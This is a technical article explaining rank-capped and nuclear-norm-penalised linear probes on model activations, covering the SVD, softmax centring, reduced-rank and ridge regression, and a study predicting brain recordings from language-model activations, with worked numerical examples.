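# Rank-constrained and nuclear-norm regularized linear probes for model activations

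## Linear probes, weight matrices and rank

A linear probe is a small linear model that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the numbers the network computes along the way. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries at a given point, for example whether the middle layers of a language model separate nouns from verbs. Training changes only the probe, not the network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which compares probe designs for Google's language models, credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio (2016).

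A rank-constrained probe is a linear probe whose prediction may depend on only a few directions in activation space, however many dimensions that space has. A researcher can impose this restriction with a hard cap on the rank of the probe's weight matrix, or with a penalty on the matrix's nuclear norm, which encourages a low rank without fixing it in advance. A three-by-three matrix is large enough to show nearly all the linear algebra behind both methods.

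### What a linear probe computes

An activation is the vector x of d numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position in the text. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, d is 2,048. To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on n examples, records the activations x₁, …, xₙ, and pairs each with a label from a list of K classes. The probe has a weight matrix W, with K rows and d columns, and a bias b of K numbers. From an activation it computes K scores, or logits:

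z = Wx + b

Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and a class scores highly when the activation points along its row. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Training minimises the cross-entropy over W and b, where the cross-entropy is the sum over the n examples of −log p for the correct class. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the same formula for the logits in its linear probes of current models, and trains separate probes to recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence.

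If the property is a set of K numbers rather than a class, the probe omits the softmax and predicts Wx + b, with W and b usually fitted by least squares. An unconstrained multiclass probe is a softmax probe with no limit on the rank of W. It can be trained with or without weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights).

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

Suppose that training on three classes and three activation coordinates has produced this matrix:

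```
      [  3  −1   1 ]
W  =  [  1  −3   1 ]
      [ −1   1  −5 ]
```

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each vᵢ is a unit vector in activation space, each uᵢ is a unit vector with one entry per class, and the vectors on each side are orthogonal to one another. The singular values σᵢ are non-negative numbers, by convention in falling order. For the matrix above they come out whole:

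| Singular value | Activation direction v | Effect on the three classes u |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (1, −1, 2)/√6 | (1, 1, −2)/√6 |
| 3 | (1, −1, −1)/√3 | (1, 1, 1)/√3 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, −1, 0)/√2 |

The top line describes a measurement of the activation along (1, −1, 2) that raises the scores of classes 1 and 2 and lowers that of class 3. The bottom line describes a weaker measurement that distinguishes class 1 from class 2.

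The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which is three here. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for probes. The rank cannot exceed the smaller of K and d. A matrix has rank r or less exactly when it factors as W = AB, where A is K × r and B is r × d. The input factor B maps the activation to r numbers, and the class factor A maps those numbers to K logits. A rank-capped probe is trained in this factored form with r fixed, which can greatly reduce the number of weights. For 45 part-of-speech tags and activations of 1,024 numbers, a full W has 46,080 entries, while the two factors at r = 10 have 10,690 in total.

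The rows of B span the readout subspace, and only an activation's component in this subspace affects the prediction. Any activation can be written as x = p + q, where p is its projection onto the readout subspace and q is the orthogonal remainder. Every row of B lies in the subspace, so Bq = 0 and Wx = AB(p + q) = ABp. Two activations with the same p therefore get the same logits, however much they differ in the other d − r dimensions. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, call those other dimensions "private" because activity along them stays in the input population and does not affect the predicted output. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use the term "probe-invisible subspace". Both terms describe the fitted probe, and the network's later layers may still make heavy use of directions that the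 probe ignores.

The factors A and B are not unique. For any invertible r by r matrix M, AM⁻¹ and MB give the same W. Replacing B with MB can change its rows but not their span, so the subspace should be defined rather than the individual rows.

### The direction that softmax ignores

For a softmax probe, the rank of the trained W overstates the number of directions in use. Adding the same vector c to every row of W adds c·x to every logit. The common factor exp(c·x) then cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same for every activation. Conversely, *On the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate and convergence rate* (2020) proves that two weight matrices give identical softmax outputs only if they differ by such a shift.

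In the example, the piece with singular value 3 is a pure shift. Moving an activation along (1, −1, −1) raises all three logits equally. The activation (1, 0, 0) has logits (3, 1, −1), and (2, −1, −1) has logits (6, 4, 2); both give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. To remove the redundancy, subtract the mean of the rows, here (1, −1, −1), from each row:

```
           [  2   0   2 ]     [  1   1 ]
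centred W  [  0  −2   2 ]  =  [  1  −1 ]  [ 1  −1   2 ]
           [ −2   2  −4 ]     [ −2   0 ]  [ 1   1   0 ]
```

The centred matrix makes the same predictions and has rank two, with the factors A and B on the right. In general, centring makes the K rows sum to zero, so any one row follows from the rest and at most K − 1 are independent. *Fisher Width* (2026) also arrives at K − 1 by taking one class as a baseline and keeping weights only for the others.

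So K classes need rank at most K − 1, and the rank of a weight matrix is meaningful only after subtracting the mean row. The best rank-two approximation to a matrix, in squared error, keeps its two largest singular values. In the uncentred example, it keeps 6 and 3 and drops 2. The rows for classes 1 and 2 then both become (2, −2, 1), so the probe can no longer distinguish those classes, yet it retains a direction that has no effect on any probability. The approximation would lose nothing if the mean row were subtracted first.

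Where does a leftover mean row come from? The gradient that *A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* (2019) derives is a sum over examples of (predicted probabilities − correct label) times the activation. Probabilities sum to one and so do the entries of the label vector, so every column of the gradient sums to zero. Plain gradient descent without weight decay thus never moves the mean row, and whatever is there at the end is the random initialisation. (Adam, the optimiser in much of the probing literature, rescales each weight's step separately and does not preserve this exactly.)

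Centring W = AB only centres the columns of A, which cannot raise the rank, so the softmax redundancy uses up none of the rank that a cap on the factored probe allows. Every softmax model whose centred matrix has rank r can be factored with that same r. A cap of K − 1 or more does not restrict the predictions. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried ranks of 2, 4, 10 and 45 on a task with 45 tags, against a default of 1,000. They note that the number of outputs already bounds the rank of a linear probe. The softmax shift lowers that bound to 44, so their settings of 45 and 1,000 allow exactly the same predictions.

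### Two classes, three classes, several outputs

With two classes, K − 1 is one. The probability of class 1 depends only on (w₁ − w₂)·x plus a constant, so a two-class probe is always a single direction and a rank cap has no effect. Many probes now in use have two classes. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is one vector w, whose products with the activations are averaged over the text, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also describes a linear probe as one learned direction. Research on low-rank probes is of little use for such detectors unless several are trained together.

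With three or more classes, a probe's rank depends on the data. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) fed Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and trained a softmax probe to recover the distribution's mean from nine possible values, 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Accuracy ranged from 0.87 at the bottom layer to 0.99 at the top. Nine classes allow a rank of up to eight, but a few principal directions dominated the similarities among the nine probe vectors. This makes sense for an ordered quantity, where neighbouring values have similar probe vectors. Sarfati and colleagues also point out that the probe vectors for three classes can all lie on one line, which gives a rank of one.

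That last case depends on the bias. Let s be the activation's position along the line, and let the logits be −s, β and s. The middle class wins whenever s lies between −β and β. Without the bias, it never wins outright. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) give the general rule in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. Without a bias, a class whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows can never come first. When the rows lie on a line, this rules out every class except the two at the ends. A probe without a bias may therefore need an extra direction to pick out the same classes, so anyone comparing ranks across papers should check whether the probes have a bias. Sarfati and colleagues set theirs to zero, which did no harm because they did not cap the rank.

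A probe with K − 1 directions can rank the classes by probability in any order, but a probe capped below K − 1 cannot produce some of these rankings. Grivas and colleagues show that with four classes, two directions and no bias, only 12 of the 24 rankings are possible. They also searched 150 public language and translation models for words that could never be ranked first, and found some in only 13. But all the models they searched had at least 256 dimensions in the output layer, so the result offers little reassurance about a probe capped at two or three directions.

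Probes with several separate outputs have no shared shift to discount when counting rank. If a probe predicts two yes-or-no properties, each with its own sigmoid, or two numerical targets, W has two rows and a rank of up to two. Capping the rank at one forces the probe to predict both from the same activation direction, which is a substantive claim about how the network stores them.

### Three ways to measure the size of W

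The rank of W is the number of its nonzero singular values, regardless of their size. Three common norms take size into account. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch an activation.

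| | W as trained | W after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 6, 3, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Rank | 3 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | 11 | 8 |
| Frobenius norm | 7 | 6.32 |
| Spectral norm | 6 | 6 |

Subtracting the mean row from a weight matrix never increases its rank, Frobenius norm or nuclear norm. *A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* notes that the centred matrix has the smallest Frobenius norm of all the equivalent matrices. Weight decay penalises the squared Frobenius norm, so it shrinks the mean row, which doesn't affect the predictions, without a separate centring step. The nuclear norm matters here because it is the tightest convex relaxation of rank, and its convexity makes it possible to penalise it directly during training.

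The nuclear and Frobenius norms are easy to confuse. In a passage on description length, Pimentel and colleagues equate the squared nuclear norm with a multiple of the trace of WᵀW, but that trace is the squared Frobenius norm. In the example, the squared Frobenius norm is 49 and the squared nuclear norm is 121. Their definition of the nuclear norm and their training objective are correct, but the Gaussian prior they then derive corresponds to ordinary weight decay, which does not specifically favor low rank.

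Rank has one advantage over all three norms. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases. A probe carries over from one model to the other by absorbing the inverse map into W, which preserves its rank but generally changes its singular values. If every activation doubles, for example, the matching W has half the nuclear norm. Nuclear norms measured on different networks or layers are therefore not comparable unless the activations share a scale.

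### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians capped the rank of regression coefficient matrices long before researchers probed neural networks. Anderson (1951), in *Estimating Linear Restrictions on Regression Coefficients for Multivariate Normal Distributions*, derived maximum likelihood estimates for a regression with several outcomes whose coefficient matrix has a known, reduced rank. Izenman (1975) named the method reduced-rank regression. It has a closed-form solution in the least-squares case. Neuroscientists later used it to study how one brain region drives another. In language-model probing, the rank cap was first used in 2019, in Hewitt and Manning's probe for syntax trees and in Hewitt and Liang's work. Both studied models such as ELMo and BERT, which are now of historical interest.

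Researchers have limited a probe's rank for two different reasons. Hewitt and Liang did it to limit the probe's capacity. A probe with many free weights can memorise which label goes with which word, and its high accuracy is then weak evidence about the network. They measured this risk using arbitrary labels. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, used rank to measure the size of the subspace that encodes a property. They raised the number of dimensions step by step until accuracy came within a set tolerance of the best, and took that number as the subspace's size. Because Hewitt and Liang wanted a simple probe, they kept a linear classifier after the projection. Hernandez and Andreas used a small nonlinear network there in their main experiments, so that a weak classifier would not make the subspace look larger than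 it was. Their dimension counts are therefore not ranks of a linear probe's W, and in their supplementary tests linear softmax probes with the same number of dimensions generally did somewhat worse.

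## Reduced-rank regression on activations

Reduced-rank regression finds the best weight matrix of any given rank for a probe that predicts numbers, such as ratings, coordinates or measurements. A researcher fits the unrestricted probe once and decomposes its predictions, which gives the solution for every rank. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used the method to predict recordings of human brain activity from language-model activations.

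### The solution in three steps

The n activations form the rows of an n × d matrix X, and their targets form the rows of an n × K matrix Y. Subtracting each column's mean from both matrices removes the need for a bias term. Wu and Pillow point out that leaving the means in usually adds one to the rank. The probe's predictions are then the rows of XWᵀ, and reduced-rank regression minimises the sum of squared errors, ‖Y − XWᵀ‖², over all W of rank r or less.

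1. Fit ordinary least squares with no cap. This gives Ŵ = YᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹ and the fitted outputs Ŷ = XŴᵀ.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of Ŷ. Its right singular vectors are unit vectors with one entry per output. Put the leading r of them in the columns of a K × r matrix Vᵣ.
3. Project the coefficients onto those vectors: Wᵣ = VᵣVᵣᵀŴ.

The result comes already factored, with class factor A = Vᵣ and input factor B = VᵣᵀŴ.

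To see why this is the minimum, split the error in two. Least squares leaves a residual Y − Ŷ that is orthogonal to every column of X, and therefore to the predictions of any linear probe. By Pythagoras,

‖Y − XWᵀ‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XWᵀ‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on W. The second measures how far the rank-constrained probe's predictions are from the unconstrained probe's predictions, Ŷ. The constrained predictions have rank at most r, and the closest such matrix to Ŷ is ŶVᵣVᵣᵀ, which keeps the r largest singular values of Ŷ. This matrix equals XWᵣᵀ, so a probe of rank r can produce it, and no probe of that rank can do better.

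The cap increases training error by the sum of the squares of the singular values of Ŷ that it discards. Raising the cap by one adds one row to B and leaves the existing rows unchanged. Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2011), in *Optimal Selection of Reduced Rank Estimators of High-Dimensional Matrices*, also note that the columns of A are orthogonal unit vectors and that the r numbers in Bx are uncorrelated across the training examples. If the singular values are distinct, only one pair of factors has both properties, apart from signs. Using this pair resolves the ambiguity between B and MB, but the choice is only a convention.

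The inverse in step 1 does not exist when the activations have more dimensions than there are examples. Bunea and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse instead, and the formula still minimises the training error. But the uncapped probe can then usually reproduce its training targets perfectly (Ŷ = Y). When it does, step 2 becomes a principal component analysis of the targets, and the activations do not affect which output directions it keeps. This is one reason to add a ridge penalty.

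### A worked example with three coordinates

Suppose that an activation has three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1, 100 and 1000. There are two outputs, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 0.5x₂, with no noise. Least squares recovers

```
      [ 1   0    0 ]
Ŵ  =  [ 0   0.5  0 ]
```

The outputs have variances 1 and 0.25 × 100 = 25, so there is a total of 26 to explain. Three methods that each keep a single activation direction give very different results:

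| Method at rank 1 | Coordinate kept | Output variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, then regression | x₃ | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Truncating the coefficient matrix | x₁ | 1 of 26 (3.8%) |
| Reduced-rank regression | x₂ | 25 of 26 (96.2%) |

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the outputs. Here the direction of greatest variance is x₃, but neither output depends on x₃, so a regression on it alone predicts neither of them.

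Truncation uses only the coefficients. The singular values of Ŵ are 1 and 0.5, so the best rank-one approximation to Ŵ keeps the coefficient on x₁. The coefficient on x₂ is half as large, but x₂ has ten times the standard deviation, so it typically moves its output five times as much. Reduced-rank regression accounts for this difference because it decomposes the fitted outputs, which depend on both the coefficients and the spread of the activations.

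Wu and Pillow give the general condition for truncating the SVD of Ŵ to match reduced-rank regression. If the singular directions of Ŵ line up with uncorrelated directions in the activations, each one contributes σ²s² to the output variance, where s is its singular value and σ² is the variance of the activations along it. Reduced-rank regression then keeps the directions with the largest σ²s², while truncation keeps those with the largest s. The two methods agree at every rank if the activations have the same variance in all directions, as they do after whitening.

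Truncation also differs from reduced-rank regression in that its predictions depend on the units of the activations. If we divide x₂ by 10, its coefficient rises from 0.5 to 5, and truncation now keeps x₂. Reduced-rank regression makes the same predictions after this change, or after any invertible linear map of the activations, because least squares produces the same Ŷ. Truncating a trained softmax probe also gives results that depend on the units.

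### Weighting the outputs

Reduced-rank regression is sensitive to the units of the outputs. If we multiply y₁ by 10, its variance becomes 100, while the variance of y₂ is 25. The rank-one solution then switches to x₁ and explains 80% of the new total variance. So someone who probes for several properties at once has to decide how much an error in each one matters.

A weighting matrix makes that decision explicit. Choose a positive definite K × K matrix Γ and minimise the trace of (Y − XWᵀ)Γ(Y − XWᵀ)ᵀ. To solve this, multiply the outputs by Γ^(1/2), follow the three steps, and convert back:

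Wᵣ = Γ^(−1/2) VᵣVᵣᵀ Γ^(1/2) Ŵ

Here Vᵣ holds the leading right singular vectors of ŶΓ^(1/2). If Γ is diagonal and contains the inverse variance of each output, this amounts to standardising the outputs first.

Wu and Pillow weight the errors by the inverse of the noise covariance, which gives less weight to noisy outputs and is the maximum likelihood choice under Gaussian noise. Since the noise covariance is unknown, they start from the identity matrix and alternate between fitting W and re-estimating the covariance from the residuals, usually for one to ten rounds. They tested this on recordings from primate visual cortex, using 111 neurons in area V1 to predict 37 in area V2. The weighted version predicted held-out activity better than the ordinary one at every rank above 3, though a ridge penalty helped more.

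### Canonical correlation and partial least squares

Two other methods use the outputs to find a few activation directions. Canonical correlation analysis finds the direction in the activations and the combination of outputs that are most correlated. Partial least squares, in its simplest form, takes the singular vectors of the cross-covariance between outputs and activations to get the pairs of directions with the highest covariance.

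The methods differ in how they treat the covariance of the activations. Let S = XᵀX/n be that covariance, T = YᵀY/n the covariance of the outputs, and C = YᵀX/n the cross-covariance. The least-squares coefficients are CS⁻¹, and each method amounts to a singular value decomposition of a different matrix. The table below adds a third output to the example, y₃ = 0.1x₃, with a variance of 10, which brings the total output variance to 36.

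| Method | Matrix | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ | Value for x₃ | Explained at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | S | 1 | 100 | 1000 | 27.8% |
| Truncation | CS⁻¹ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.8% |
| Reduced-rank regression | CS^(−1/2) | 1 | 5 | 3.16 | 69.4% |
| Partial least squares | C | 1 | 50 | 100 | 27.8% |
| Canonical correlation analysis | T^(−1/2)CS^(−1/2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |

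Truncation divides the cross-covariance by the activations' full covariance, which cancels out their spread entirely. Partial least squares does not divide at all. It therefore counts the spread twice over, once because a widely varying coordinate moves the output more, and again because covariance is in units of the coordinate itself. That is why it prefers x₃, whose effect on the outputs is smaller than that of x₂. Reduced-rank regression divides by the square root of the covariance, and the squares of its values, 1, 25 and 10, are exactly the output variances. (Many implementations of partial least squares extract later directions one at a time, after subtracting what the earlier ones account for, so only the first direction has to match this decomposition.)

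Canonical correlation analysis also removes the scale of the outputs. Without noise, all three coordinates predict their outputs perfectly, so the method does not rank one above another. If noise of variance 25 is added to y₂ and noise of variance 10 to y₃, the correlations of x₂ and x₃ with their outputs drop to 0.71. The method then ranks x₁ first because y₁ is still perfectly predictable, even though x₁ accounts for only 1/36 of the variance that a linear probe can predict. Reduced-rank regression still ranks x₂ first.

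Neither answer is wrong, but canonical correlation analysis may be the better choice if the outputs have no natural scale, since there is then little reason to favour those with large variances. The two methods find the same activation directions if reduced-rank regression uses the weighting Γ = T⁻¹, and Wu and Pillow note the equivalence for outputs that are already whitened. Weighting by the inverse residual covariance of the uncapped fit also gives the same subspace, because T is the sum of the fitted and residual covariances.

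### Adding a ridge penalty

Activation coordinates are often strongly correlated, and in that case small changes in the data can produce large changes in Ŵ. Ridge regression stabilises the fit with weight decay, λ‖W‖². Mukherjee and Zhu (2011), in *Reduced Rank Ridge Regression and Its Kernel Extensions*, combined this penalty with a rank cap and found that the problem still has an exact solution. They add d artificial examples to the data:

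```
X*  =  [   X   ]        Y*  =  [ Y ]
       [ √λ·I  ]               [ 0 ]
```

The squared error on these augmented data is ‖Y − XWᵀ‖² + λ‖W‖², which is the penalised objective, so the three steps apply unchanged to X* and Y*. Without the rank cap, the solution is the ordinary ridge estimate R = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. Step 2 then decomposes X*Rᵀ, which consists of the fitted outputs XRᵀ with the block √λRᵀ underneath. The rank-constrained solution is VᵣVᵣᵀR.

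It is tempting to leave out the extra block and decompose XRᵀ alone. The vectors in Vᵣ are then the leading eigenvectors of RXᵀXRᵀ, whereas the exact solution needs those of R(XᵀX + λI)Rᵀ. The two matrices differ by λRRᵀ. Wu and Pillow have the shortcut in their main text, where they describe the ridge version as the same steps with R in place of Ŵ, but the derivation in their appendix arrives at the exact version. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* (2021), which fits a linear network model to recordings from mice, uses the augmented matrices. (It also reduces the recordings to 100 principal components before fitting, so any predictive direction outside those components is lost before the regression starts.)

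The shortcut and the exact method can keep different directions. In one example, y₁ = x₁, where x₁ has variance 1, y₂ = 0.06x₂, where x₂ has variance 100, and λ equals the number of examples. Ridge regression shrinks the first coefficient from 1 to 0.5 and barely changes the second. The shortcut compares the variances of the shrunken predictions, 0.25 and 0.35, and keeps x₂. The exact method compares 0.50 with 0.36 and correctly keeps x₁, which gives a penalised loss per example of 0.86, compared with 1.00 for x₂. In general, the shortcut multiplies the exact method's weight along a principal axis with variance v by v/(v + λ/n), which reduces the weight most for activation directions with low variance.

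Simulations by Mukherjee and Zhu suggest that a ridge penalty is useful even when the rank cap already restricts the probe. They used 50 inputs, 20 outputs and 100 training examples, and varied the correlation between inputs and the singular values of the true coefficients. They report that combining the penalty with the rank cap gave lower error in every setting than reduced-rank regression, partial least squares, principal components regression or ridge regression alone. The advantage over using the penalty or the rank cap alone was largest when half the singular values were zero. On a small industrial dataset with 56 observations, ridge regression alone came a very close second to the combined method.

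The penalty also affects the apparent rank. On the visual cortex recordings, Wu and Pillow found that held-out performance peaked at rank 4 without a penalty and at rank 7 with one. Rank estimates should therefore be reported with the penalty used. The ridge version also loses invariance to linear maps, because the size of the penalty depends on the coordinates in which the weights are expressed.

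Mukherjee and Zhu give an example with two inputs and two outputs in which the outputs are nearly rank one, although the coefficient matrix has rank two. The inputs have a correlation of 0.95, so their sum varies much more than their difference. The outputs have a variance of about 31 along one direction and 0.2 along the other, and the smaller variance is below the noise variance of 0.25. Unpenalised reduced-rank regression would estimate a rank of one. Nearly low-rank predictions therefore do not imply a low-rank W, since correlated activations can also produce them.

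### From language models to brain recordings

Neuroscientists often use a language model's activations to predict how people's brains respond to the same words. A successful prediction shows that the activations contain relevant information, but they have thousands of coordinates, so it is hard to tell which part is responsible. In October 2026, Paris and Finn used reduced-rank regression to find out how many activation directions the prediction requires.

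They used three public datasets of people listening to natural speech:

| Dataset | Participants | Material | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | 9 | a 30-minute podcast | 1,330 electrodes in or on the brain |
| Cars 2 | 3 | a film with about 8,000 spoken words | electrodes inside the brain |
| Deep fMRI | 8 | spoken stories | functional MRI |

The activations came from five depths in each of GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large, which date from 2019 to 2024 and are well behind current models. A GPT-2 with random weights served as a control. Each electrode contributed a separate output for every time lag around the start of a word. Paris and Finn kept the electrodes and voxels (small cubes of brain tissue in an MRI scan) that at least one model and layer predicted better than chance. This left 1,200 electrodes for Podcast, 439 for Cars 2 and 618,587 voxels for fMRI.

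Within each training set, they fitted a ridge regression from activations to recordings and computed the singular value decomposition of its fitted outputs. They multiplied the ridge coefficients by the leading k right singular vectors to get k activation directions, then orthonormalized them. They projected the activations onto these directions, fitted a new ridge regression with its own cross-validated penalty, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual recordings on held-out data. They repeated this for ranks that generally doubled from one up to the full width of the activations. For comparison, they ran the same refit on the leading k principal components.

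When the penalty is nonzero, this procedure may not give the exact rank-constrained ridge minimiser, because Paris and Finn decomposed the ordinary fitted outputs without the extra block that represents the penalty. Their subspace can therefore differ from the optimal one, and the refit cannot correct this because it only searches within the chosen subspace. Decomposing the augmented fit and refitting with the same penalty would have given the exact solution. Their fMRI procedure departs further from the exact method. The response to a word is spread over several seconds, so they fitted four delays and merged the resulting directions into a single k-dimensional basis. The final fMRI regression has four delayed copies of k inputs, so k is the number of activation directions, not the rank of the whole weight matrix.

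The shortcut probably doesn't invalidate the main comparison, because the refitted probes use only k activation directions and their held-out scores are valid. The shortcut also favours high-variance directions, which makes its subspace more like that of principal component analysis, so it is unlikely to have caused a large gap between the two.

Paris and Finn summarised each sweep by its saturation rank, the smallest rank at which the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of held-out correlation across electrodes or voxels had all reached 99% of their own peaks. They interpolated between the tested ranks. This criterion is stricter than one based on the average, which a few well-predicted electrodes could satisfy. They excluded any percentile whose peak correlation was 0.005 or less; without this exclusion, the saturation rank of some layers rose by about 1,000. They also varied the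 99% threshold, and reduced-rank regression saturated at a lower rank than principal components at every value. The gap widened as the threshold rose.

Across the three datasets, 1–3% of the activation dimensions were enough to recover full prediction performance. The mean saturation rank on Podcast was 20, while principal component analysis generally needed hundreds of dimensions. Many low-rank probes outperformed ridge regression on the complete activations, which suggests that the discarded directions mostly contributed noise. Principal components brought no such improvement, so compression alone does not explain it. As in the worked example, the directions in which activations vary most are not the ones that best predict the outputs.

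The rank of 20 depends on both the activations and the recordings. Nearby electrodes and neighbouring time lags pick up overlapping signals, so the outputs may have few distinct directions to predict. Correlated activations can lower the apparent rank further. Paris and Finn leave open whether the limit comes from coarse recordings or from information the language models lack. Better recordings of the same brains might well give a higher rank.

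**Transfer to other people and datasets.** If the subspace reflects something general, it should work for people whose data were not used to fit it. Paris and Finn learned the directions from all participants but one, then fitted only the final regression to the person left out. The transferred subspaces came close to peak performance with tens of dimensions, far fewer than principal components needed. In Podcast and fMRI, they needed about as many dimensions as subspaces learned from the person's own data, and sometimes fewer. The difference between transferred and own-data subspaces was larger in Cars 2, where only two other people were available to learn from. All participants in a dataset heard the same material, so this tests whether the directions generalise to new brains but not to new texts.

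Moving between datasets changes the texts as well as the people, and often the recording method. In all six pairings, transferred subspaces recovered performance more slowly as the rank rose than subspaces learned on the target dataset, but faster than transferred principal components. Some of the loss seems to come from the change in texts, because principal components, which do not depend on the recordings, also transferred poorly, and their loss had a correlation of 0.58 with that of the learned subspaces across models, layers and pairings.

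Paris and Finn also tested which properties of a word were easier to decode from the learned subspace than from the same number of principal components. Position in the sentence and the uncertainty of GPT-2's next-word prediction stood out in all three datasets, while word concreteness stood out only in fMRI. The pattern across properties was similar in the two electrode datasets (a correlation of 0.70), but neither resembled the fMRI pattern. The loudness of the speech was also easier to decode from the learned subspace, although the models had received only a transcript. Paris and Finn attribute this to linguistic features that correlate with loudness. A property can therefore be decodable from the subspace even if the model doesn't represent it and it doesn't drive the brain response.

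**The random network.** An untrained GPT-2 has learned nothing about language, but its activations still differ from word to word. The study counts how many electrodes or voxels each layer predicted better than chance:

| Dataset | GPT-2 weights | Input layer | 25% | 50% | 75% | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | random | 350 | 197 | 128 | 127 | 90 |
| Podcast | trained | 275 | 435 | 467 | 535 | 541 |
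| Cars 2 | random | 107 | 63 | 37 | 47 | 51 |
| Cars 2 | trained | 103 | 156 | 172 | 197 | 225 |
| fMRI | random | 144,979 | 316,842 | 307,353 | 294,695 | 284,196 |
| fMRI | trained | 296,089 | 342,502 | 334,932 | 343,213 | 317,423 |

Training makes a large difference with electrodes. In the final layer on Podcast, the trained network predicts six times as many electrodes as the random one. At the input layer, the random network predicts slightly more in both electrode datasets, probably because arbitrary vectors are enough to identify words. In fMRI, the random network reaches 86–93% of the trained network's count at every depth above the input. A significant fMRI prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything the brain also uses, though these counts do not measure how accurate the predictions are.

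Paris and Finn include the random network among the six model conditions behind their 1–3% result but do not report a separate saturation rank for it. If this untrained network's predictions also saturate at about 20 dimensions, the low rank would reflect the recordings and the words more than what language models learn. Comparing the saturation ranks of the trained and untrained networks would help settle this.

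## Softmax probes with a fixed cap on rank

When the target is one of K classes instead of a set of numbers, a researcher can apply the same cap by putting the factored weight matrix inside a softmax:

p = softmax(ABx + b)

The cap applies only to the product AB, so every class keeps its own free bias.

### Training the two factors

No formula gives the best A and B. Reduced-rank regression has one because it weights errors the same way for every example, whereas the weighting in cross-entropy varies between examples. Near the uncapped solution, cross-entropy behaves like a squared error in the logits with the weighting matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities for a given example. This matrix is close to zero for a confident prediction and much larger for an uncertain one, so no single weighting Γ fits the whole dataset.

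These probes are usually trained by gradient descent on both factors at once. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W = AB, then the gradient is GBᵀ for A and AᵀG for B. Both gradients are zero when both factors are zero, so at least one factor has to start from random values. Hewitt and Liang trained their factors with Adam. They halved the learning rate after each pass through the data that did not reach a new lowest loss on the development set, and stopped after four such passes in a row.

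Another option is to alternate between fitting A and b with B fixed and fitting B with A fixed. Both problems are convex, and the first is an ordinary softmax regression on r inputs. Yee (2006) describes this method in the software guide *vgam Family Functions for Reduced-Rank Regression and Constrained Ordination* and warns that it can converge very slowly.

The joint problem is not convex. The pairs (A, B) and (−A, −B) give the same W and therefore the same loss. At their midpoint both factors are zero, so the probe ignores the activation, and its loss is higher than that of any pair that uses the activation to reduce the loss. A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Optimising over W directly would not help, because the set of matrices of rank at most r is often not convex, as *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) notes. For example, diag(1, 0) and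 diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their average has rank two.

*Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) proves that when W is factored with r at least K or d, every local minimum is global for any differentiable convex loss. Since the softmax ignores the mean row of W, the guarantee extends to r = K − 1, but it does not cover any cap low enough to restrict the probe. Even when the cap does not restrict the probe, gradients can vanish at poor solutions. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a small two-layer linear network whose best weight matrix is the identity. The gradient is zero when both factors are zero, and also along a family of solutions in which both factors have rank one. These points are not local minima, but they can slow training.

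It is therefore sensible to train from several random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss. Hernandez and Andreas trained only one probe per setting, after preliminary runs suggested that restarts made little difference to their dimension estimates, though most of their probes had a nonlinear layer after the projection. Each rank also needs its own fit because, as Yee notes, the solution at one rank is not nested within the solution at the next, unlike in reduced-rank regression. The models themselves are nested, so the lowest possible training loss cannot rise with r. If the measured loss does rise, at least one run has failed to reach its minimum.

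### Counting the parameters

The two factors contain r(K + d) numbers. Replacing them with AM⁻¹ and MB changes no prediction, and M has r² free entries, so the capped weight matrix has

r(K + d − r)

free parameters. With d = 4,096, K = 45 and r = 6, this is 24,810, compared with 184,320 for the full matrix. Both probes have another 45 biases. Yee uses one class as a baseline and so counts K − 1 rows instead of K, which lowers the totals slightly, to 24,804 and 180,224.

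Nearly all of these parameters are in B. Raising the rank from 6 to 7 adds 4,128 parameters, while a 46th class adds only 6. Even a rank-one probe has 4,140 free parameters in its weight matrix, so a low-rank probe is not small relative to a dataset of a few thousand examples.

### The reduced-rank multinomial logit and discriminant analysis

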